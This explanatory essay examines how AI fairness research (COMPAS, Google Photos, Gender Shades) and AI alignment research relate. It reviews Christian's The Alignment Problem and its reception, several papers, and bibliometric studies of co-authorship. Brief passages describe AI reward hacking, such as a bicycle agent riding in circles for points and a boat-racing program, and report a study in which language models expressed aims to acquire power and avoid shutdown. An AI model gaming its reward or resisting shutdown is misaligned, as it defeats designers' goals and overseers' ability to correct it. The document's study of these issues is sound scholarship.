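Suppose the program earns one point for each metre of progress toward a destination 200 metres away, so riding there earns 200 points. A circle that gains five metres and then loses them earns five points, so 100 circles earn 500. If the program also lost a point for each metre of retreat, circling would earn nothing, and it would have to ride to the destination to earn the 200 points. Christian takes a similar general rule from Russell, that designers should reward states of the world rather than particular actions.

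The third part, "Normativity", deals with goals that people can't easily write down as points. Machines can imitate people, as a car did in the early 1990s when it learned to steer by watching a driver. They can also learn from human feedback. In one experiment, people watched two attempts at a time by a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about an hour the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one. Leike and colleagues later proposed extending this approach to harder tasks. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework of Russell's group, a person and a machine try to maximise the same reward, but at first only the person knows what it is.

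None of these techniques depends on bias cases such as COMPAS. The examples that support these chapters, including the bicycle that rides in circles and the robot that learns a backflip, come from video games, animal psychology, child development and robotics. The bias cases at most illustrate a point about rewards that Christian makes better with other material.

Some later passages do raise the questions that COMPAS left open. On page 274 Christian warns that digital assistants will serve both their owners and the companies that made them, "like butlers who are paid on commission". A risk score also serves more than one party. On page 299 he describes research by Smitha Milli and others on a machine whose model of a person leaves out something the person cares about. Such a machine will treat the person's reasonable behaviour as a mistake and may overrule it. Northpointe's score likewise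 did not account for the difference in false alarms that mattered most to its critics.

Christian's thesis that fairness and safety are one project depends much more heavily on the cases. Without Google Photos, Buolamwini and COMPAS, his book would be a good history of reinforcement learning, but it would have no argument for bringing the two research communities together. The cases are evidence that machine learning already fails to do what people want outside the laboratory, and the later chapters offer methods for making it succeed.

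The methods in the third part do not fully fit the COMPAS dispute. They suit preferences that are hard to state, as with a backflip, which people recognise when they see one, but ProPublica and Northpointe could each state exactly what they wanted. In his conclusion, on pages 327 and 328, Christian hopes for systems that grasp "our intentions and preferences" as well as explicit commands. Such a system would have dealt well with the bicycle case, but it would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS.

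### What reviewers made of the bias chapters

General reviewers tended to read the book as largely about bias. The Kirkus review of *The Alignment Problem* opens with the word2vec analogy, then moves to the "gorillas" label and criminal sentencing, and the reviewer asks how to make machines "reliable and bias-free". The reviewer quotes Alciné, himself a programmer, as saying that the algorithm was not at fault and "did exactly what it was designed to do". The reviewer overstates the sentencing case by saying that machine-assisted recommendations overwhelmingly give white people lighter punishments than Black and Latino people. ProPublica's published comparison was of forecasts for Black and white defendants. The review covers children, imitation and self-driving cars only after these cases.

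Blinkist's *The Alignment Problem summary* reduces the 496-page book to two key ideas, the first of which is "AI is often racist". It begins with Alciné opening the Google Photos app. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that alignment means removing racial bias.

The newspaper praise that publishers reprint is less informative about the bias chapters. W. W. Norton's page for *The Alignment Problem* quotes David Shaywitz in the *Wall Street Journal*, who describes the book as a survey of machine learning and its challenges. Cathy O'Neil's endorsement on the same page says that it "masterfully surveys the 'AI fairness' community" and introduces some of its main characters. Stuart Russell's describes it as a tour of the ways AI goes wrong and of the people trying to fix it. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they are poor evidence of what reviewers thought, but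 they do show that Norton wanted approval from both the AI fairness and alignment communities.

In *The Alignment Problem*, a review for a journal of psychiatry and law, Declan Grabb (2024) uses Christian's sentencing examples to warn forensic psychiatrists, who advise courts, that putting a decision into an algorithm does not protect it from bias. He says that the algorithms perpetuated biases "instead of accurately assigning parole". This blurs Christian's account, in which the scores were about equally accurate for both groups and the dispute was over the kinds of mistake they made. Grabb is also concerned about how AI agents that act on a user's computer will respond to a suicidal patient, which Christian's examples from 2016 could not have covered.

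Robert Wiblin, interviewing Christian for 80,000 Hours, said that the book held too much material to cover. He asked how neural networks work and then started "maybe a third of the way in", at reinforcement learning. The episode page for the nearly three-hour interview advertises ten stories, including the dopamine riddle, the Danish bicycle and the robot gymnasts, but none about a bias case. The page does link to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, and Christian brings up the report himself. Wiblin and Harris had a reason for their focus, since their listeners were already interested in long-term risk. But it separated the bias cases from the concerns about advanced AI that Christian had tried to connect them with.

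Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a blog review of Christian's book, spends more time on fairness, as an example of how hard it is to decide what people mean by human values. The reviewer complains that Christian never says how serious he thinks the threat from unaligned AI is, though he reports that a growing number of AI researchers fear the end of the world. The reviewer still recommends the book to almost anyone as an introduction to AI risk.

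In *Algorithmic bias* (2022), on the blog Trying to Understand, the blogger says he picked up Christian's book because he was "a little bit scared general AI is gonna kill us all". The book didn't calm him, but the fairness chapter distracted him for a while, and he went on to work through the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. Christian had hoped readers would see algorithmic bias and the danger from general AI as one subject, but this reader enjoyed the fairness chapter as a break from the danger he feared.

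### The argument on the Alignment Forum

*[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian* is a review by lsusr on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss technical work. lsusr searched the book for mistakes and found that Christian had dealt with nearly every objection a few pages later. Two sections near the top of the review, "Racist Machines" and "The Mathematics of Social Justice", cover the bias cases.

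To explain fairness, lsusr supposes that Black and white people use marijuana equally often but that police arrest Black users more often. If everyone arrested gets the same punishment, Black users as a group are punished more for the same behaviour. If sentences are adjusted so that both groups are punished equally for each use, an arrested white person might get seven times the sentence of an arrested Black person. Someone has a complaint either way, and only more equal policing would remove the cause.

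The review then misstates the central result. Christian reports a conflict between different measures of fairness, but the review describes a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

Lsusr concludes cheerfully that replacing human judges, who have always been biased in ways nobody could inspect, with "transparently racist algorithms" is a great improvement, because people can debug an algorithm. The same hope lay behind Burgess's summary sheets. The argument applies less well to COMPAS, because Northpointe kept its workings from defendants and courts. ProPublica could measure the pattern of errors only because it obtained the scores under Florida's public records law.

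Commenters on the review argued in detail about Google Photos. Lsusr repeated the explanation that the training data included too few Black people. Gwern, whose page on the tank legend Everitt and colleagues cited, answered that the same software labelled white people as dogs and seals, and that journalists ignored this. His source was an article by a former technical leader at Google, who wrote that the training data had included people of all races. Another commenter concluded that the software sometimes confused people with animals, and that one of those confusions happened to match an old racist insult. This commenter thought no set of labelled pictures could have taught the software which mistake was unforgivable.

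A third commenter checked the source and found it weaker than Gwern suggested. The former Google employee gives no figures for how often each mistake happened and shows no pictures of the seal labels. The claim about data means only that the training set was not exclusively white, and according to the same article, standards for a good photograph still favour white faces. The exchange then became an argument about the press. Gwern complained of a double standard, and the third commenter accused him of attacking a straw man.

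The thread matters because Christian mostly blames the data for the error, while Russell blames a loss function that treated every mistake as equally bad. If the former employee is right that the data were varied, Russell's explanation becomes more plausible. The second commenter's suggested repair also fits Russell's account. It would block labels such as "gorilla" unless the software is almost certain that the picture shows no human, which has the same effect as penalizing that mistake very heavily. None of the commenters offered data from Google's training set, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

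Another reader in the thread wrote pages of notes defending COMPAS while reading Christian's account of its critics, then found that Christian made the same case some pages later. This is a small sign that the chapter persuaded sceptical readers that Christian was being fair.

### Other popular books

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, appeared in August 2017 and could have drawn on only two of the four cases, Google Photos and COMPAS. *Gender Shades* and Amazon's tool were not yet public. Tegmark had recently co-written *Research Priorities*, which mentioned race once, in a sentence about who loses work to automation.

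Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, after all four cases had become public. In the preface, Russell says the book is about why superior machine intelligence might be "the last event in human history" and how to prevent that. The second of its three parts focuses on the problem of control, which he defines as keeping absolute power over machines more powerful than people. The first chapter compares the arrival of such machines to a message from aliens who will land in 30 to 50 years, which humanity answers with an out-of-office reply. Russell uses Google Photos as a small, familiar example of what goes wrong when designers fix an objective in advance. Christian endorsed *Human Compatible*, praising its argument about AI risk, and Russell later endorsed Christian's book. Although they shared a diagnosis, Christian devoted most of a hundred pages to the people harmed by existing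 software, and Russell devoted about one to Google's error.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also came out after all four cases were public, so timing could not explain an omission from either. Their subjects would explain it better. Ord, a philosopher, writes about threats to humanity's survival from every source, including AI, and Critch and Krueger set fairness aside when they chose the same focus. Yudkowsky's 2014 chapter with Bostrom opened with the example of a mortgage algorithm that discriminated by race, but the claim in the 2025 book's title is about superintelligent machines. COMPAS could at most illustrate that claim, since a score from 1 to 10 gives almost no evidence about how a machine with its own aims would behave.

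| Book | Case | Place and length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Google Photos | About a page | Illustration of a badly chosen loss function |
| *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | Google Photos | Chapter 1 | Evidence that models can fail people whom the data neglect |
| *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | Buolamwini's audits | Chapter 1 | Evidence for the same point, with measurements |
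| *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | COMPAS | Introduction, much of Chapter 2, part of Chapter 3 | Evidence that fairness goals conflict and that arrests are a poor proxy |

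## Did fairness researchers cite alignment work in return?

A few fairness researchers cited alignment work, mostly in papers written to comment on safety research. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, wrote the most direct example, a reply to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Landmark fairness papers of the same period took little from alignment research, even where they reached similar conclusions.

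### Real accidents for three of the 2016 problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) take three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed and match each with a real system that went wrong. They observe that few safety studies had checked the categories they used against real disasters. Their short workshop paper went online in January 2024, but the newest works it cites date from 2020, so they probably wrote it years earlier.

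Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as their examples for safe exploration. A Tesla Model S running its Autopilot feature crashed near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, and an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Journalists focused on the engineering faults. Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe find these faults unsurprising, because both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. They are more interested in what the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates crashes, found about the safeguards.

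Uber's managers could check afterwards how their test drivers had behaved, but they "rarely did so", and the driver in Tempe was distracted by a phone throughout the trip. The agency blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Tesla's driver could override Autopilot, an ability safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but he had come to rely on the automation and did nothing. In both cases people failed to use a safeguard of the kind that theory recommends. This adds to the doubts about Amodei and colleagues' remark on systems that only make recommendations, since the person in charge may not step in.

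The crashes fit the label "safe exploration" only loosely. The 2016 agenda uses it for the risk that a system tries something disastrous in order to learn, and neither car was experimenting in that sense. A white truck against a bright sky looks more like distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe leave out. The investigators' findings about the safeguards hold under either label.

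Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations. Researchers showed how to break the anonymity of the viewing records that contestants used, and subscribers sued in 2009. Netflix cancelled a contest after the lawsuit. US law protects video records unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without that protection. They contrast it with screen addiction among young people, which carries less legal risk and has had little influence on companies' decisions.

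Raji and Dobbe object to the assumption of "benevolent designer intent" because the people who control a system can knowingly put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. Netflix, for example, stood to gain from the exposure of its customers' records, whereas nobody gains when the 2016 agenda's cleaning robot knocks over a vase. They also count harms that occur before anyone uses a system, such as low pay for data labelers and the energy used in training.

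Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight, where frequent checks are impractical, is IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so the tool learned from official guidelines and journal articles. They argue that this made it too general and slow to adapt. In 2018 regulators approved a drug for any tumour with a certain genetic mutation, based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

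Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down "as a result". The article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017, before the drug was approved, so the drug cannot explain the shutdown, though it can still illustrate the tool's weakness. They add that Watson did best in genomics, where the data are structured and consistently recorded, and suggest that some tasks may suit machine learning better than others.

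### The conclusions, and the missing bias cases

Raji and Dobbe offer three conclusions for discussion:

- Safety researchers should study errors in engineering practice, including integration and maintenance, as well as flaws in a system's theoretical design.
- They should test their list of safety problems against real cases, because a speculative model can misrepresent how engineers and users behave.
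- When they judge an accident, they should consider its effect on everyone involved, and not only whether the system matched its designers' intentions.

Three hand-picked cases can show that the 2016 vocabulary misses something, but not how often it does. The evidence is strongest for the crashes, whose causes official investigators established.

The third conclusion challenges narrow definitions of alignment. Raji and Dobbe discuss neither COMPAS nor hiring software, though COMPAS would have been a good example, because Northpointe was content with the score. They bring up face recognition only because developers need millions of faces to train and test it, which Raji and Dobbe regard as a privacy violation built into the method. They do not discuss the error rates in *Gender Shades*.

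They must have known about the cases they left out. Raji had written about audits with Joy Buolamwini, and the privacy point cites a 2020 paper on face recognition auditing that Raji wrote with Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and others. One advantage of their choice is that safety researchers already recognise a fatal crash as an accident. But a reader who thinks of safety mainly as protecting bodies and property, which Critch and Krueger described as the usual view, could accept most of the argument without thinking about discrimination.

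### Abstraction without alignment

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticise their own field for treating fairness as a property of software. They say it is a property of whole systems, such as courts and workplaces, that include people as well as machines. The paper appeared that January at the conference now called FAccT and has 73 references, none of them to alignment work.

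The first of their five "traps," the Framing Trap, is the failure to model the whole system that ought to be fair. In a made-up example, a risk tool recommends detention for 300 people in each of two groups of 1,000, so its makers can truthfully guarantee that it treats the groups equally. But if judges follow 90% of the recommendations for one group and 60% for the other, the court as a whole treats the groups unequally, detaining 270 people from the first and 180 from the second.

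Selbst and colleagues discuss COMPAS under the Formalism Trap, the belief that mathematics can capture everything fairness means. They cite the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe and Chouldechova's result, and conclude that people have to choose between definitions of fairness according to context. They suggest that in criminal justice, false positives may matter most because they keep people locked up. They also doubt that any formula would be enough, because law and politics treat fairness partly as a matter of procedure and leave it open to challenge.

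They return to COMPAS when they discuss how technology changes the behaviour of the people it measures. Its questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested, and a defendant who understands how the answer will be used may lie. If the tool assumes honest answers, its scores would then be wrong. This resembles reward hacking, except that the people being measured, rather than the machine, exploit the measure.

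Two of the other traps are reusing a tool in a setting it was not made for and failing to foresee how it will change its surroundings. The last is assuming that the answer must be technology. For risk scores, Selbst and colleagues want designers to consider alternatives first, such as default release for defendants charged with non-violent crimes. Leike and colleagues instead assumed that somebody will build a capable agent and asked how to train it.

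*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered side effects, gamed objectives and unfamiliar settings, was two and a half years old when Selbst and colleagues published their paper. They drew instead on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Their paper is about the methods of fairness research, so the omission is no sign of hostility. They were able to analyse COMPAS as a failure of specification without using the alignment literature.

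### Language models and "safety" in quotation marks

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask whether the benefits of ever larger language models outweigh the drawbacks. They describe such a model as a system that strings words together by probability, with no reference to meaning. The paper does not cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or any work by Bostrom, Christian, Gabriel or Leike. It cites Dario Amodei only as a co-author of the GPT-3 paper and of *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI post, and not for his work on AI safety.

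The paper comes closest to alignment in its warning about "value-lock", in which a model trained on text from one period keeps repeating that period's views after society has moved on. For example, Black Lives Matter changed how Wikipedia covered shootings of Black people. Even large companies probably cannot afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up with such changes. Bender and colleagues add that the training data will miss movements that the media ignore. Alignment researchers who want machines to learn human values face the same difficulty, because even a machine that perfectly learned the values in its data would learn old ones.

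Bender and colleagues put the word "safety" in quotation marks in a passage on testing models for bias. They argue that nobody can verify a model's safety, even for a single group, without dealing with the power relations that cause the harm. They add that definitions of inappropriate behaviour change, as they did with the #MeToo movement, and that any fixed definition will match some people's views and not others'. They are criticising verification in general and do not single out any alignment author.

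They take their methods from value sensitive design, in which designers identify everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it, and work with them on what it should do. This approach starts from the question of whose preferences should count, which Leike and colleagues had set aside.

The absence of alignment work from the reference list doesn't show that Bender and colleagues were indifferent to it. The list also has no entry for Buolamwini, Julia Angwin or Chouldechova, even though Gebru, a co-author of the paper, wrote *Gender Shades* with Buolamwini. The paper is about text, and its evidence of bias comes from studies of language models.

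*Fairness and machine learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that MIT Press published in 2023, covers classification, causality, US discrimination law and datasets, but none of its nine chapters is about alignment or AI safety. *The Means of Prediction*, by the economist Maximilian Kasy, has one chapter on value alignment and another on fairness, both in a part on regulating algorithms. Kasy treats the two as neighbouring problems for regulators, along with privacy, automation and explainability.

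### Fairness as a warning to alignment

*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), a paper from information systems (the study of how organisations use computing), explicitly criticises alignment research. It calls algorithmic fairness "just a precursor to a larger debate on value alignment" and cites a 2019 work by Russell, almost certainly *Human Compatible*, as an example of an abstract debate that had not yet been confronted with reality.

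*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that other human values will probably prove as difficult as fairness. Researchers tried to make software fair with a single constraint, then with several, and with different kinds of learning, but none of these could guarantee fair outcomes at scale. The paper says the alignment debate has nonetheless concentrated on rules to ensure that machines obey human values, "whatever they may be", and recommends treating values as something that people shape and negotiate while they use the technology.

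The complaint about rules is unfair to Russell, who wants machines to stay uncertain about people's preferences. The complaint about negotiation is harder to answer, because learning people's existing preferences would not have settled the COMPAS dispute. Christian had also claimed that fairness and alignment belong together, but he expected alignment methods to help. In this critique, the failures of fairness research are a reason to doubt those methods.

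Osoba and colleagues had used the literature in a similar way a year earlier. They make a case about value alignment in general, a term they borrow from alignment researchers, but they take most of their evidence from fairness research.

### AI safety from another tradition

Dobbe's later work with Íñigo de Troya and others develops the reply to Amodei and colleagues in a different direction. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, FAccT 2025) examines what goes wrong when designers leave out the wrong details. It starts from Selbst and colleagues' traps and points out that everybody in a large organisation simplifies, not only programmers. A caseworker in a job centre and a data scientist each understand part of a system, and harm can occur when their simplified pictures don't match.

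De Troya and colleagues write about "AI safety" throughout, but they take their theory from system safety engineering. In the engineer Nancy Leveson's version, an organisation keeps a system safe by monitoring signals about its state and responding before it leaves a safe range. For a job recommendation tool, this takes software that treats applicants fairly, complaint channels, adequate laws and someone with the power to enforce them. Under this theory, it is a safety failure if an applicant sees fewer good vacancies because of biased hiring data. They thus treat discrimination as part of AI safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommended that year, but they use an older idea of safety that does not depend on a machine's objectives.

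### Papers that draw on both

Some alignment papers cite the fairness critique. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) cites both Selbst and colleagues and *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and others on machines that accept correction. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the same fairness paper along with a 2022 paper on reward gaming by Joar Skalse and colleagues. These citations show that some people who work on alignment have read the fairness paper, but not how much either citing paper relies on it.

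Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, combine the two literatures far more thoroughly. The 22 authors presented their paper at FAccT and addressed it to fairness researchers, whom they urge to prepare for systems that act more independently. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with four characteristics that increase it:

- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
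- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if someone had designed it for a measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

COMPAS would rank low on directness of impact and long-term planning. The scale only compares systems with one another, so using it doesn't require deciding whether a classifier really has goals.

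Chan and colleagues draw on ideas from alignment research. They explain reward hacking with the boat-racing program that Everitt and colleagues and Christian had also described. They add that a system trained on the right objective may still do something else in a new environment, and that many different goals give a system reasons to acquire money or power. As early evidence, they cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained with more reinforcement learning more often expressed such aims, including avoiding being shut off. They caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

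They take evidence of present harm and an account of who suffers it from the fairness literature. They cite *Gender Shades* three times, always in a group of references, so it counts as a passing mention. They connect the two literatures through an argument about incentives, which is that a company may know its system could exploit a flawed reward and still release it if the harm will fall on other people.

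Some in Chan and colleagues' own audience also object that AI agency is a myth that hides the decisions of developers and the labour of badly paid workers. Chan and colleagues share the concern but argue that people who insist a machine can't have agency will not notice when they hand over their own. In their view, humans remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring.

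Their proposed remedies mostly extend fairness methods. Auditors usually examine systems already in use, which may be too late for an agent that acts widely and quickly. The proposals therefore include simulations and small trials before release, documentation of what a system appears to be optimising, and perhaps a threshold of agency above which regulators would bar systems from fields such as health care and criminal justice.

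The paper is limited evidence about fairness researchers because several of its authors had worked on alignment. David Krueger, one of its senior authors, had worked on the reward modelling agenda and co-written the 2020 report on extinction risk. Chan acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov co-wrote the reward gaming paper by Skalse, and Lauro Langosco was first author of one of the papers cited on systems that go wrong in new environments. Several of the alignment citations are therefore to the authors' own work. The paper is better evidence that alignment researchers were taking their ideas to a fairness conference than that fairness researchers had gone looking for them.

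## How far apart are the two literatures, by the numbers?

Chan and colleagues drew on both literatures, but a single paper can't show how common that is. Several research teams have classified papers in bulk to find out. Some looked at who writes papers together, others compared subjects and conferences, and one used a language model to check whether each paper mentions the other field. Each team separated safety from ethics differently, so their figures are hard to combine.

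### A network of 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller carried out the most detailed study of who works with whom. They posted it in December 2025, and a shorter version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They measured distance with a co-authorship network, which links two researchers if they have written a paper together.

The initial sample was 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover natural language processing (software that handles human language), and three, including FAccT, specialise in ethics or safety. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, are missing because the official proceedings did not yet include them.

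Two filters reduced this collection to 6,442 papers. The first kept papers with at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The second used a language model to classify, from each remaining paper's title and abstract, whether its main topic was safety or ethics.

In a test on papers of known type, the keyword search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The real rates are probably lower, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The search also had false positive rates of 41% and 56%, which is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance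 agreement, but 111 divided by 120 is also 0.925, so the figure seems to be plain agreement. The model still looks reasonably accurate, since it matched the two checkers on 109 and 113 decisions.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They call a paper "pure" safety if it scores 1 and "pure" ethics if it scores 0, and anything in between is mixed. They score each author the same way, on all of the author's papers taken together.

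The word lists make these labels crude. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the ethics list includes "transparency". A fairness paper can therefore count as mixed if it mentions testing, as can a paper on the inner workings of a neural network if the paper mentions transparency.

Roytburg and Miller left authors with only one paper out of the network, which reduced it from 20,690 people to 4,564. The labels of the people who remained are very different from those of the people who left:

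| | Only safety | Only ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| 16,126 authors with one paper | 52.1% | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| 4,564 authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

*The middle row follows by subtraction from the published totals.*

About half (51%) of the authors in the network are mixed, largely because of how the label works. An author becomes mixed by writing one mixed paper, or one paper of each pure type, so the chance rises with every publication. If authors drew their papers at random from the 6,442, about 59% of those with two papers would be mixed, and about 81% of those with three. The actual figure is lower, so researchers do specialise. Still, about half of the people who publish repeatedly on these subjects have used vocabulary from both lists. The data can't separate those who worked on both subjects from those who happened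 to write "transparency" in an abstract.

### What the 83.1% measures

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% for authors, which they describe as more than four out of five collaborations taking place between people "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics. Homophily is 71.2% in a second network, which links papers that share an author.

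The 83.1% has an odd feature. Homophily is 73.5% for the safety group and 68.2% for the ethics group, and one would expect the overall figure to lie between the two. The explanation is in the counting. Suppose the network has 100 links:

| Type of link | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety author with safety author | 46.9 |
| Ethics author with ethics author | 36.2 |
| Safety author with ethics author | 16.9 |

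*Worked out from the published percentages.*

The first two rows add up to the overall figure of 83.1%. Links involving a safety author make up 63.8% of the total, and links between two safety authors make up 46.9%, so the safety group's share is 73.5%. For the ethics group, the figures are 53.1% and 36.2%, which gives 68.2%. Both shares are below the overall figure because the 16.9% of links that cross groups count toward both groups' totals. The same arithmetic reproduces every row of the study's homophily results, within rounding.

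This also shows that the calculation did not treat mixed authors, who make up half of the network, as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller can't have left them out either, because homophily would then have been 100%. By their definitions, a pure safety author's papers contain no ethics terms and a pure ethics author's papers contain no safety terms. A paper written by one of each would contain no terms from either list, but every paper in the dataset contains at least one. The mixed authors must therefore have counted as safety or ethics authors, so the description of the collaborators as "exclusively focused" on one field can't be right. Neither version of the study states the rule for assigning mixed authors to one side or the other.

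The 83.1% figure also means little without a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller used two. One keeps every link and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom the links lead to. The researchers report that homophily is significantly higher than in both but don't give the chance values. The 100 links above allow a rough estimate. Safety authors are at about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors at about 45%, so about 51% of the links would join members of the same group if people chose partners without regard to field. The large gap between 51% and 83% is the study's strongest evidence that the two communities are separate.

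Some of the gap comes from the method, however. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Two people who wrote all their papers together have identical scores, whatever their interests. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, so co-authors would look more alike in the real network than in the shuffled one even if people chose co-authors without regard to field. A fairer test would compare each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

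Roytburg and Miller also measured homophily without the authors who had the most collaborators. It rose to 85.8% without the top 100 and to 90.7% without the top 400, so these authors account for a disproportionate share of collaboration across fields.

The paper network looks much less divided. Of the links that involve a safety paper, only 46.5% lead to another safety paper, and the rest lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to authors who work in both fields. Someone who writes one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers connects the two papers, even if the two sets of coauthors never meet. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the safety papers' figure to 62.0%.

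### Bridges that chance would also build

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of all bridging connections between the fields, but the underlying result is about authors. The published version has the same mistake. To get the figure, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected 1% or 5% of the network, about 46 or 228 people. They repeated the calculation on both null models.

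| Authors removed | Share of chains through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| None | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | Top 1% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

About 88.1% of the chains between safety and ethics run through the top 5% of authors. When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the share is still 86.4%, a statistically significant but tiny difference. In any network with a few very busy collaborators, most short chains run through them, however the members are divided into two groups. The figure therefore describes how AI researchers in general work together and is little evidence about the border between safety and ethics.

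Roytburg and Miller also call the bridges extremely fragile, because the share carried by the top 1% falls to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors. It falls to zero in both null models too. The most likely reason is that they chose the top 1% before removing anyone. That group has only about 46 members, so the removal would take out all of them. A new top 1% picked from the remaining authors would almost certainly have had a share above zero.

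They write that the decline is much faster than in the null models, but their own figures show that it is no faster. After 200 authors are removed, the share carried by the top 5% falls by 37 percentage points in the actual network, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links.

### Five steps apart

Roytburg and Miller's third headline result is the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links. Such a chain connects 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Cross-field pairs are therefore about four-fifths as likely to be connected this way as chance would predict, a modest difference next to the gap in homophily.

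The appendix to the 2025 version gives more detail:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Two ethics authors are less likely to be within five steps of each other than a safety author and an ethics author are. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-field pairs with the average of the two same-field groups, and the close-knit safety researchers pull that average up. Part of the apparent separation therefore reflects how closely safety researchers work with one another. At seven steps the gap is no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller's published version leaves out the appendix, including this table, the keyword lists and the checks on the filters, but adds a link to the code and data.

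In both versions, Roytburg and Miller note that the study measures co-authorship, not citation. They describe the findings as evidence of social and institutional separation, "not necessarily a complete lack of intellectual cross-pollination". They chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, whereas citations are noisy, have a direction and are an imperfect sign of influence. But a fairness researcher could regularly cite alignment papers without ever collaborating with an alignment researcher, and two people could write a paper together that cites only one of the two fields.

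The study excludes preprints and everything before 2020, which limits what it can show about the bias cases. It therefore contains none of the alignment agendas that could have cited COMPAS when the case was new, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the reward modelling agenda, and Critch and Krueger's report. It covers the generation of researchers who came after these agendas.

### Different conferences and different evidence

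The preprint *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. The number of safety papers per year grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers, at 1,213.

About 97% of the safety papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences, compared with 66% of the ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 1,708 papers in total. A fairness researcher who attends a large machine learning conference will therefore come across plenty of safety work, but a safety researcher could easily attend the same conference every year and never read a FAccT paper.

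The two literatures differ more in their subjects than in their conferences. Just over 11% of the safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, six of them only incidentally, and none name Black communities. Only three of 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the language of safety.

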